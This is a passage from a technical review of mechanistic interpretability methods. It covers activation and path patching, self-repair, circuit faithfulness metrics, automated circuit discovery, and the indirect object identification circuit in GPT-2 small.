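The third row corrects an apparent error in their table, which gives a different final name and describes the effect in reverse. They recommend small changes when searching for components and a wide range of changes when testing a finished explanation.

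An older method corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle MLP layers appear two to five times as important for recalling facts as word replacement did. In GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different heads for indirect object identification. With noise, one early head that detects repeated names seemed to harm performance, although it normally helps. Its attention pattern largely disappeared in the noisy run, which suggests that noise had disrupted the mechanism being studied. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement.

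Even with good prompts, patching heads one at a time misses much of a circuit. Using word replacement and logit differences, researchers in one study detected only one of the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. They set a strict threshold for detection, two standard deviations from the average effect, but they also concluded that finding the full circuit requires more specific interventions.

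### Choosing what to measure

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because each component's contribution to it is approximately additive. Probabilities can make an important head look dispensable. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the logit difference between them starts at zero, and two heads each add 3 to it. Removing one head halves the logit difference from 6 to 3, but lowers the probability of the favored answer only from 99.8% to 95.3%.

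| Heads present | Logit difference | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.998 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

Removing one head lowers the probability by less than five percentage points and would not change accuracy. Removing the second lowers the probability by another 45 points. Each head contributes the same amount to the logits whether or not the other is present, so the heads are not redundant.

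The logit difference can mislead too. In the example with "Mary" and "John", a patch that damages the model so badly that both names get equal logits would raise the difference from −1 to 0, which counts as restoring 25% of the behaviour under the formula. Checking the two logits separately guards against this, because a real restoration should raise the logit of "Mary" and lower that of "John". Measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full probability distributions can also detect changes in the rest of the output.

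### Two heads that each seem useless

Some heads are redundant. For example, heads A and B might send the same information to a later head, which needs it from only one of them.

| Clean outputs | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| Neither | −1 |

Noising A alone in the clean run has no effect, and neither does noising B alone, but noising both lowers the logit difference by 4. Adding the individual effects therefore misses the pair's contribution. In the corrupted run, restoring either A or B alone recovers 100% of the difference, so adding the denoising effects would overstate the pair's contribution.

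If the later head needed both inputs, the results would be reversed. Noising either one would have the full effect, and denoising just one would have none. Running both tests therefore shows how components depend on each other, as well as which ones matter. With more than two redundant heads, though, even removing pairs may have no effect, and testing every possible group quickly becomes impractical.

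*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that several tests agree. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the result should carry over to new prompts. Ablating a single redundant head can leave the behaviour intact, so the ablation test also has to remove heads in groups.

### Patching one connection

Ordinary patching affects everything that comes after the patched component. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another. To test a connection from head A to a later head C in the noising direction, researchers

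1. run both prompts and save the activations;
2. replace A's clean output with its corrupted one in C's input only, keeping everything between them at its clean value;
3. compute C's new output;
4. insert that output into the clean run, let the later layers respond, and measure the logit difference.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the second step amounts to

$$x_C' = x_C - h_A + h_A'$$

where $h_A$ and $h_A'$ are A's clean and corrupted outputs. Researchers can make this change in C's query, key or value input separately, which tests for the three kinds of composition. Unlike a composition score computed from weights, the result shows whether the model uses the connection on these prompts.

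Path patching can also distinguish two situations that look identical in ordinary patching. A may affect C only through a component B, or A may affect C directly while B amplifies the signal. Patching the direct path has an effect only in the second case. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit for indirect object identification.

Testing the queries, keys and values for all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small takes 28,512 experiments, without counting MLP layers. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. It can rank all components at once, but it assumes that effects are linear. For example, if a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient through its softmax is close to zero, even when a large change would move the attention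 elsewhere.

### Self-repair

Redundant heads do the same work as each other even when no head has been removed, whereas in self-repair, later components change what they do after a researcher removes an earlier one. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found backup heads that copy the correct name more strongly when the usual heads are removed.

To measure self-repair, one compares the removed component's direct contribution to a logit with the amount by which the logit falls:

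$$\text{repair} = \text{direct contribution} - \text{fall in the logit}$$

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model. Later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. At that rate, removing a component that adds 2 to the correct logit would lower the logit by 0.6. The ablation would show that the component matters but understate its direct contribution by 70%.

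In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several model families and tested the models on ordinary text. Self-repair occurred throughout, but was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes later components overcompensated.

Part of the effect comes from normalization, because removing a head also changes the scale. In the worked example with "red" and "blue", the change in scale made up for 37% of the loss without any other component taking over. Rushing and Nanda found that this mechanism can repair up to about 30% of a head's direct effect in real models.

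Another cause is that some later components normally work against the removed head. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lower the logit of the leading prediction, and Rushing and Nanda traced some repair to small sets of neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and erase less when that output is reduced. Heads that suppress copying can have the same effect. These components are responding to a weaker signal, so they don't need any ability to detect damage.

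The reason models develop backup heads is less clear. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so it can't be explained only by training that randomly switches off parts of the network. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer may act to correct whatever error remains in the current prediction.

Researchers can block self-repair by freezing later components at their original values, as Kamath and colleagues did when they steered heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But freezing also blocks any legitimate influence the head has through those components, so it measures a different effect than the same experiment without freezing. A large gap between the two effects is a reason to examine the later components.

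### When patching a direction misleads

A head's output may contain several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction. If $v$ has length 1, the patched activation is

$$h' = h + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h\right) v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), showed that such a patch can control the output even when the model does not normally use the patched direction. For example, suppose a network takes an input $x$ of 1 or −1, has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally equals the third.

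Patching from $x = 1$ into $x = -1$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the units from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1) and the output from −1 to 1. This reverses the answer without changing the third unit. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and uses it to activate the second. Patching the first or second unit alone would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in GPT-2 small when they trained a direction in an MLP layer that changed the model's answer on indirect object identification. The effect depended heavily on a part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. Searching for the direction with the strongest effect makes this problem more likely, because any combination of components that changes the output scores well.

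In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. A real representation can also have some components that the next layer ignores, so their presence alone doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argued that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

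The toy network still shows that a successful patch isn't enough to establish a direction's role. A useful check is to patch again after removing the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. If the effect disappears, the original patch probably depended on an unusual combination of activations. Testing on prompts unlike those used to find the direction also helps, though a direction that is inactive on one set of prompts may have a real role on others.

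### Patching weights instead of activations

Activation patching may identify a head that passes on a decisive signal even if the signal originates elsewhere. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find where training stored an ability. They give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same prompt, and copy the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model.

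To measure the effect, they find a direction in the tuned model's residual stream that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. They then compute how similar the patched model's activation is to this direction, and scale the result so that the base model scores 0 and the tuned model scores 1. The score has the same form as the 75% calculation above.

For an instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B highlighted attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching highlighted neurons in early MLP layers. Removing a few of the heads from the tuned model sharply reduced its performance. Restoring them in the base model recovered little of the behaviour, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons supply the signal and the middle-layer heads collect and route it.

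This account is plausible, but the method may favour neurons. It copies all of a neuron's weights but only a head's $W_Q$ and $W_O$, because several heads can share the same key and value weights. Sun and colleagues also traced signals back from the most important heads and found many of the same neurons, with an average overlap of 35% across six tasks. But some overlap is expected, because both searches target the same direction in the residual stream.

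Weight patching needs two models with the same architecture, so it can locate what changed between them but can't show how one model acquired all its abilities. It also needs a reliable direction for each task, and Sun and colleagues found one for only six of the instruction types they tried. Testing every neuron in the 3-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours. A gradient-based estimate took six seconds and found 80% of the same top 1,000 neurons, but only 49% in a 13-billion-parameter model.

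### Removing attention or MLP layers from a given depth

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, ask at what depth each type of layer stops mattering. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, they set all attention outputs to zero from a chosen layer onwards, and separately did the same for the MLP outputs. The table shows how this affected the model's original top prediction for the word after "It would be a good idea to use this technique when".

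| First layer affected | Rank without attention | Rank without MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

Nishikawa and colleagues infer that the final choice of word depends more directly on the MLP layers than on attention. On this prompt, that is clear only when the removal starts in the first few layers. When it starts anywhere from layer 8 to layer 16, the original choice ranks at least as high without the MLP outputs as without attention. Removing the MLP outputs from layer 12 onward changes the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, by 5.0, compared with 0.6 for attention. So the later MLP layers seem to affect the model's confidence more than its ranking of this word.

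In another test, they removed attention outputs at every position except the last and measured predictions at earlier words in "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". When they started the removal at layer 13, the entropy of the prediction changed by 0.3 after "recognition" and by 2.1 after "symbolic". How much a prediction depends on late attention therefore varies by position within the same text, and an average over positions would hide this.

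The method can show when a whole type of computation matters without requiring a contrasting prompt, but it can't identify the heads or the information involved. Starting the ablation later also removes fewer layers, which partly accounts for smaller effects. The published results cover two prompts in one model. Nishikawa and colleagues acknowledge that zero ablation may disrupt the remaining layers, and they leave comparisons with mean ablation to future work.

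## Assembling heads into a circuit: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Unlike the two-head model of the simplified names task, GPT-2 small has to detect which name is repeated, and do so in ordinary sentences. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how it does this, and researchers have used their circuit as a test case ever since.

The prompts combine 15 templates with 100 first names, with the two names in either order. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, and the average difference across all prompts was 3.56. A contrasting set fills the same templates with three different names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". Activations from these prompts keep the grammatical information but contain no information about a repeated name.

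### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the final word, where the model makes its prediction. They used path patching to find the earlier heads that affect this prediction, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on.

The researchers patched each head's direct path to the logits and found three heads that strongly favour the correct name, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer then head, both counted from zero). These heads, called name movers, give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at each name through the heads' OV matrices and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the name but lower its logit. The researchers speculate that these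 negative name movers limit the loss when the model is wrong.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Patching their queries pointed to four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which attend from the final word to the second "John". Without the normal input from these four heads, the name movers attend more to the first "John". The four are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

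These heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts that changed one or both signals, and measured the logit difference.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
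| The other name in the prompt | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 or −1 for the two columns and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, the results are close to

$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{name}}$$

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. All six measurements are above the formula's predictions, by about 0.3 on average, so a small part of the preference for "Mary" seems to depend on neither signal.

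Patching the S-inhibition heads' values revealed four heads that act at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "John", while 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend to the token after it. Patching keys added three weaker heads of the same two kinds. The induction heads rely on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Altering the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads supply the position signal. This is an unusual role for induction heads, because their output here indicates a position instead of predicting a token.

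Finally, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers to see whether they had missed anything. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight strongest of these backup heads to the circuit, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers when the model runs normally.

### The circuit on one sentence

The table follows "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" through all seven classes.

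| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that "John" is repeated and where it was |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | First "John" | Records that "John" came before "and" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "and" | Sends the same signals as the duplicate-token heads |
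| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Final "to" | Varies | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

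All three kinds of composition appear in this circuit. The previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys, the duplicate-token and induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries.

The circuit contains only attention heads, but it depends on the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little damage. Removing every MLP layer after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The researchers left the MLP layers running in all their tests of the circuit.

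### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name prompts, computed separately for each template. They did the same for heads in the circuit at positions where the circuit does not use them. Let $F(C)$ be the resulting average logit difference and $F(M)$ that of the full model.

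A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$, the gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's, is small. Here the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three weaker heads, had a gap of only 0.1. A circuit can therefore be faithful without including everything the model uses. Leaving out heads that work against the answer can even improve the faithfulness score.

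Completeness means that the circuit and the model respond alike to further damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ contains the three name movers, the full model recovers with its backup heads, while the 13-head circuit has none and fails. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so the researchers tried random sets, whole classes, and sets chosen one head at a time to cause trouble. The full circuit did well on the first two kinds. On the third, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The worst sets mixed classes, such as 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, and nobody could say what was missing.

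Minimality means that every head $v$ matters in at least one setting. There must be a set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. With the other two duplicate-token heads removed, for example, also removing head 0.1 lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, or by 37% of the full model's value. For two of the backup heads, the best set found gives a change of only about 1%. This is a lenient test, because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head.

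### What the position signal refers to

Wang and colleagues did not determine how the model represents the position of the first "John". Adding text before the sentence made no difference, so they expected the signal to mostly encode the distance between the two occurrences. Kissane and colleagues found a different answer using their sparse autoencoders. They removed features from the output of attention layer 5 one at a time and identified three that clearly mattered. All three respond to a repeated name and depend on whether its earlier occurrence came before or after "and".

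They then tested this without the autoencoders. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had different names, plus extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Only whether the repeated name came before or after "and" stayed the same. This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs gives 0%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%.

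The induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", which suggests how they could pick up this signal. That token is "and" in "John and Mary went" but "went" in "Mary and John went", so a head could distinguish the two orders from it alone. The result also fits the "second item in a parallel pair" signal that Franco and colleagues later found reaching head 9.9.

### Prompts that repeat both names

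If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then ranked the wrong name higher on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

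Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the original circuit and the full model on such prompts, where a procedure that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output. The circuit still did better than the full model, as these average logit differences show.

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
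|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The test procedure gave the circuit the answer. In the original circuit, information about repetition can come only from the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original prompts. When researchers run the circuit, they cut off all other positions, including the second "Mary", so the downstream heads receive the information that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends much more to "John" in the isolated circuit.

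Nainani and colleagues restored the connections from the repeated "Mary", adding 10 connections to the original 110 for each extra occurrence. The circuit then reached 77% of the full model's logit difference with two occurrences and 78% with three (the table's rounded entries differ slightly). Path patching found no new heads, so GPT-2 apparently reuses the same 26. This supports the roles assigned to the heads, but the circuit still doesn't account for almost a quarter of the logit difference.

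They also looked for what determines which repeated name the model suppresses. Previous-token head 2.2 often attends mainly to whichever name came first in the prompt, and the model does better when "Mary" comes first. There is still no full account of how the model selects the name to suppress.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then tested the 26-head circuit, varying one aspect of the method at a time.

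| Change to the original test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Replace outputs with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate heads outside the circuit at every position, and leave the circuit's heads intact everywhere | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
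| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The first change matters most for the circuit's interpretation. Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads but tested the circuit by removing whole heads. Testing the connections matches their hypothesis better, and the resulting circuit favors the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 does.

The result in the last row depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%, but the individual percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A prompt on which the full model barely prefers either name can dominate the average of the percentages. Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of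 the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a good average can hide poor agreement on many prompts.

Some of these choices also change the task the circuit has to explain. A circuit tested with averages over three-name prompts only has to choose between names, whereas under zero ablation it also has to determine that a name is needed. The researchers recommend stating which task a circuit should perform, and testing connections or token positions whenever the hypothesis specifies them.

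### Automated search: ACDC

Wang and colleagues chose each patching experiment by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates this step with an algorithm called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph. For GPT-2 small, *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) counts 158 nodes (the input, 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the output). Counting a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs gives 32,491 connections, or edges.

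ACDC starts with the whole graph $H = G$ and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries the incoming edges one at a time:

1. Replace what the edge $e$ carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, in addition to the edges already removed.
2. Measure how far the predictions now are from those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$.
3. Remove the edge permanently if $D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$. Otherwise, restore it.

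A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that every edge needs its own forward pass, so GPT-2 small takes about 32,000 passes for each batch of prompts.

In one test, ACDC searched for the circuit that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was less reliable in other tests. Its results depended strongly on the corrupted prompts, and on the names task they got worse when it used the logit difference instead of the divergence.

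ACDC also handles redundant heads poorly. When two heads can substitute for each other, it removes the edge it tests first and keeps the other, which has then become essential. The resulting circuit can be faithful but incomplete, and which head it includes depends on the order of the search.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply attribution patching to every edge at once. If $e$ is what an edge carries and $L$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, the edge's score is

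$$\left| (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} \right|$$

The algorithm gets the activations from two forward passes and the gradients from one backward pass, then keeps the $k$ edges with the highest scores. It can't use divergence from the full model as its metric, because that divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so all its gradients are zero.

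The scores are poor estimates of the true patching effects. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in those effects. Even so, the method recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Inaccurate scores can still rank edges usefully, and Syed and colleagues suggest using the method to shorten the list of edges before running ACDC on those that remain.

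Comparisons of this kind measure the fraction of the known circuit's edges that a method finds (the true-positive rate) and the fraction of all other edges that it wrongly includes (the false-positive rate). When nearly all edges lie outside the circuit, even a method with a low false-positive rate can return more wrong edges than correct ones. If 100 of the 32,491 edges belong to the circuit, a method with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% returns 90 correct edges and about 324 wrong ones.

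A later version, which the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits to Hanna and others, uses integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted activations, which helps when a softmax is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and the difference between their scores changes from 5 to −5. The weight on the first token falls by 0.99. The gradient at the clean end predicts a fall of 0.07, and the average gradient over five evenly spaced points predicts 0.81.

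Comparing the output with a hand-found circuit assumes that the hand-found circuit is right. Miller and colleagues tested this assumption on tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms. In one of them, an edge carries only position information, which is the same for every prompt, so the edge matters under zero ablation but not under resampling. ACDC and two other methods had seemed to fail on these models because the reference circuits were defined using zero ablation while the searches used resampling. When the type of ablation matched, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

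### Tracing routes from one forward pass

UNPACK, which Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, introduced in May 2026, needs no corrupted prompt, gradients or training. It runs the model once and divides the credit for a prediction among earlier components, working backwards:

1. Give each component credit equal to its direct contribution to the chosen logit or logit difference.
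2. Divide a head's credit among source positions according to how much each contributed to its output. For an MLP layer, divide it among neurons.
3. Split each position's share equally between the head's queries, keys and values, and divide each third among the earlier components that supplied it.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

The method holds attention weights and neuron activations at their recorded values, so it divides up a computation that has already taken place. When contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum inflates the credit. For example, contributions of 5 and −4 would turn one unit of credit into 5 and −4 units. To limit this, UNPACK keeps the divisor at no less than 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values, which is 7.2 here, so the shares become 0.69 and −0.56. Some credit is lost as a result.

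Chen and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts for the names task. For each receiving head in a known connection, they ranked the heads that feed it and recorded the best rank of any head in the expected class.

| Connection | Median rank without layer 0 | Median rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 1 | 1 |
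| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 2 | 5 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads' keys | 3 | 7 |

Without layer 0, the expected class appeared in at least 95% of cases for every connection. The method also ranked the S-inhibition heads first among inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among inputs to their keys, in line with the original patching experiments.

In the first layer, a head's credit does not match its causal importance. The five strongest heads of layer 0 received about 55% of the credit flowing into the name movers. This credit hardly depended on the task, since head 0.8 got 13.3% on the normal prompts and 13.6% on prompts with three different names. For most of the circuit's later heads, credit did depend on the task. Duplicate-token head 3.0, for example, supplied 4.4% of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads on normal prompts but only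 0.2% when no name repeated. Chen and colleagues conclude that layer 0 acts like a constant bias, while heads that matter for the task lose credit when the task is absent.

Head 0.1 is an exception. It belongs to the circuit, and removing it caused the largest change in the minimality test, but its share of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads was lower on normal prompts (10.8%) than on the controls (14.7%). A head can write different things in similar amounts on the two kinds of prompt, and comparing credit can miss this. Separating constant from task-specific credit also requires contrasting prompts, which removes part of the method's advantage.

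The credit scores also predict the effects of ablation fairly well outside this task. On ordinary text, Chen and colleagues compared how strongly each component feeds later attention or MLP layers with how much the model's performance dropped when they cut those links. Within a layer, the average rank correlation was between 0.72 and 0.96 in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Using UNPACK to choose which connections to patch therefore takes little compute, but it cannot replace patching.

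### Benchmarks of circuit discovery

Recent benchmarks no longer require a method to reproduce a circuit found by hand. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with public leaderboards and private test sets, has a track for finding circuits. Each submission is either a ranking of components or a set of circuits of several sizes, and is scored by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. This score favours methods whose circuits reproduce the model's behaviour with few components, though it still depends on how the benchmark ablates the rest.

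*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. Combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable.

Some studies rescale faithfulness like a patching result, so that the full model scores 0% on corrupted prompts and 100% on clean ones. If the full model's logit difference is −4 on corrupted prompts and 4 on clean ones, a circuit with a logit difference of 2 scores 75%. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's clean value of 4 gives 50% instead. Percentages from studies that use different formulas are not comparable.

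Other work from 2026 tests properties that an average score can hide. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a separate circuit for each prompt and builds the task's circuit from the components that enough of them share, to measure whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits also explain a model's errors. The standard names task is poorly suited to this because GPT-2 small gets 99.3% of the prompts right. A circuit that always chose the correct name would match the model's answer 99.3% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes.

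These methods are slow to extend to new tasks because most of them need matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls building these pairs the practical bottleneck and offers templates for producing them from a user's own data.

The GPT-2 circuit is also a doubtful test for AI agents that do interpretability research, because it is so well known that an agent may report the right heads from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory and names heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the main name movers. The answer attributes the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the repeated name's logit, when they mainly affect the name movers' attention.

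## Checking a head's role on ordinary text

In the names task, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends to the correct name and lowers its logit, which looks like a mistake. On ordinary text, the same head mostly keeps the model from repeating words that appeared earlier, which lowers the average loss. So a head's behavior on one task can be a special case of a broader role, though it can also be one of several unrelated roles. To tell which, researchers have to examine many texts chosen without the task in mind.

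### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, is a tool for browsing a head's behaviour over a large sample of text. They tried it on four heads, in roughly these steps:

1. Pick a head with an extreme value on some measure, such as its average attention to the token that induction would select.
2. Read the passages where it attends most strongly and guess what they have in common.
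3. Check whether cases that look different to a reader also differ in the head's queries, keys and outputs.
4. Use QK attribution, and its counterpart for the OV circuit, to find the features behind individual cases.
5. Write new inputs to test the guess.

The check was straightforward for the first head. Many of its examples were ordinary induction, but in one poem it attended most strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared before. QK attribution paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head had matched the words by rhyme, and its OV circuit then copied the line break literally, as in ordinary induction. Other heads match a word with its translation or its opposite, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The usual induction score counts only exact matches,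 so it misses this kind of induction, which is more common in the middle layers.

The second head is polysemantic. Researchers already knew that it measures line width by counting characters since the last line break, but it also links the parts of years and the parts of long words. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, separated these three behaviours into distinct clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. Few examples fell outside the clusters, but the clusters did not explain why the head's strong attention within years stops at 1986.

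The third head is the answer-selection head, but none of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, so clustering did not help. Luger and colleagues then took the "correct answer" feature and looked for other features that the head's key weights map to nearly the same place. They found several other kinds of features that mark content as relevant, almost at right angles to each other in the residual stream. For the line-width head, by contrast, the closest matches to a year feature were all about years. The comparison supports their guess that the answer-selection head has a single broad role, but they checked only a handful of examples.

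The fourth head attends to the item that doesn't belong. In one list of countries, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country not in Europe. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, including one city that did not. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance.

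The head does this by giving lower attention scores to cities in the country being mentioned. With averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive similarity (0.17), so the head's weights reverse the sign. If four local cities each had an attention score of −2 and one foreign city had a score of 0, the foreign city would get 65% of the attention among the five.

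The head followed the rule much less clearly on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambian features at the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. When they used each of the other 51 African countries instead, the median was 0.27. This is well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention. Many of the head's other examples don't clearly fit the rule, and some aren't about places.

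### Copy suppression in head 10.7

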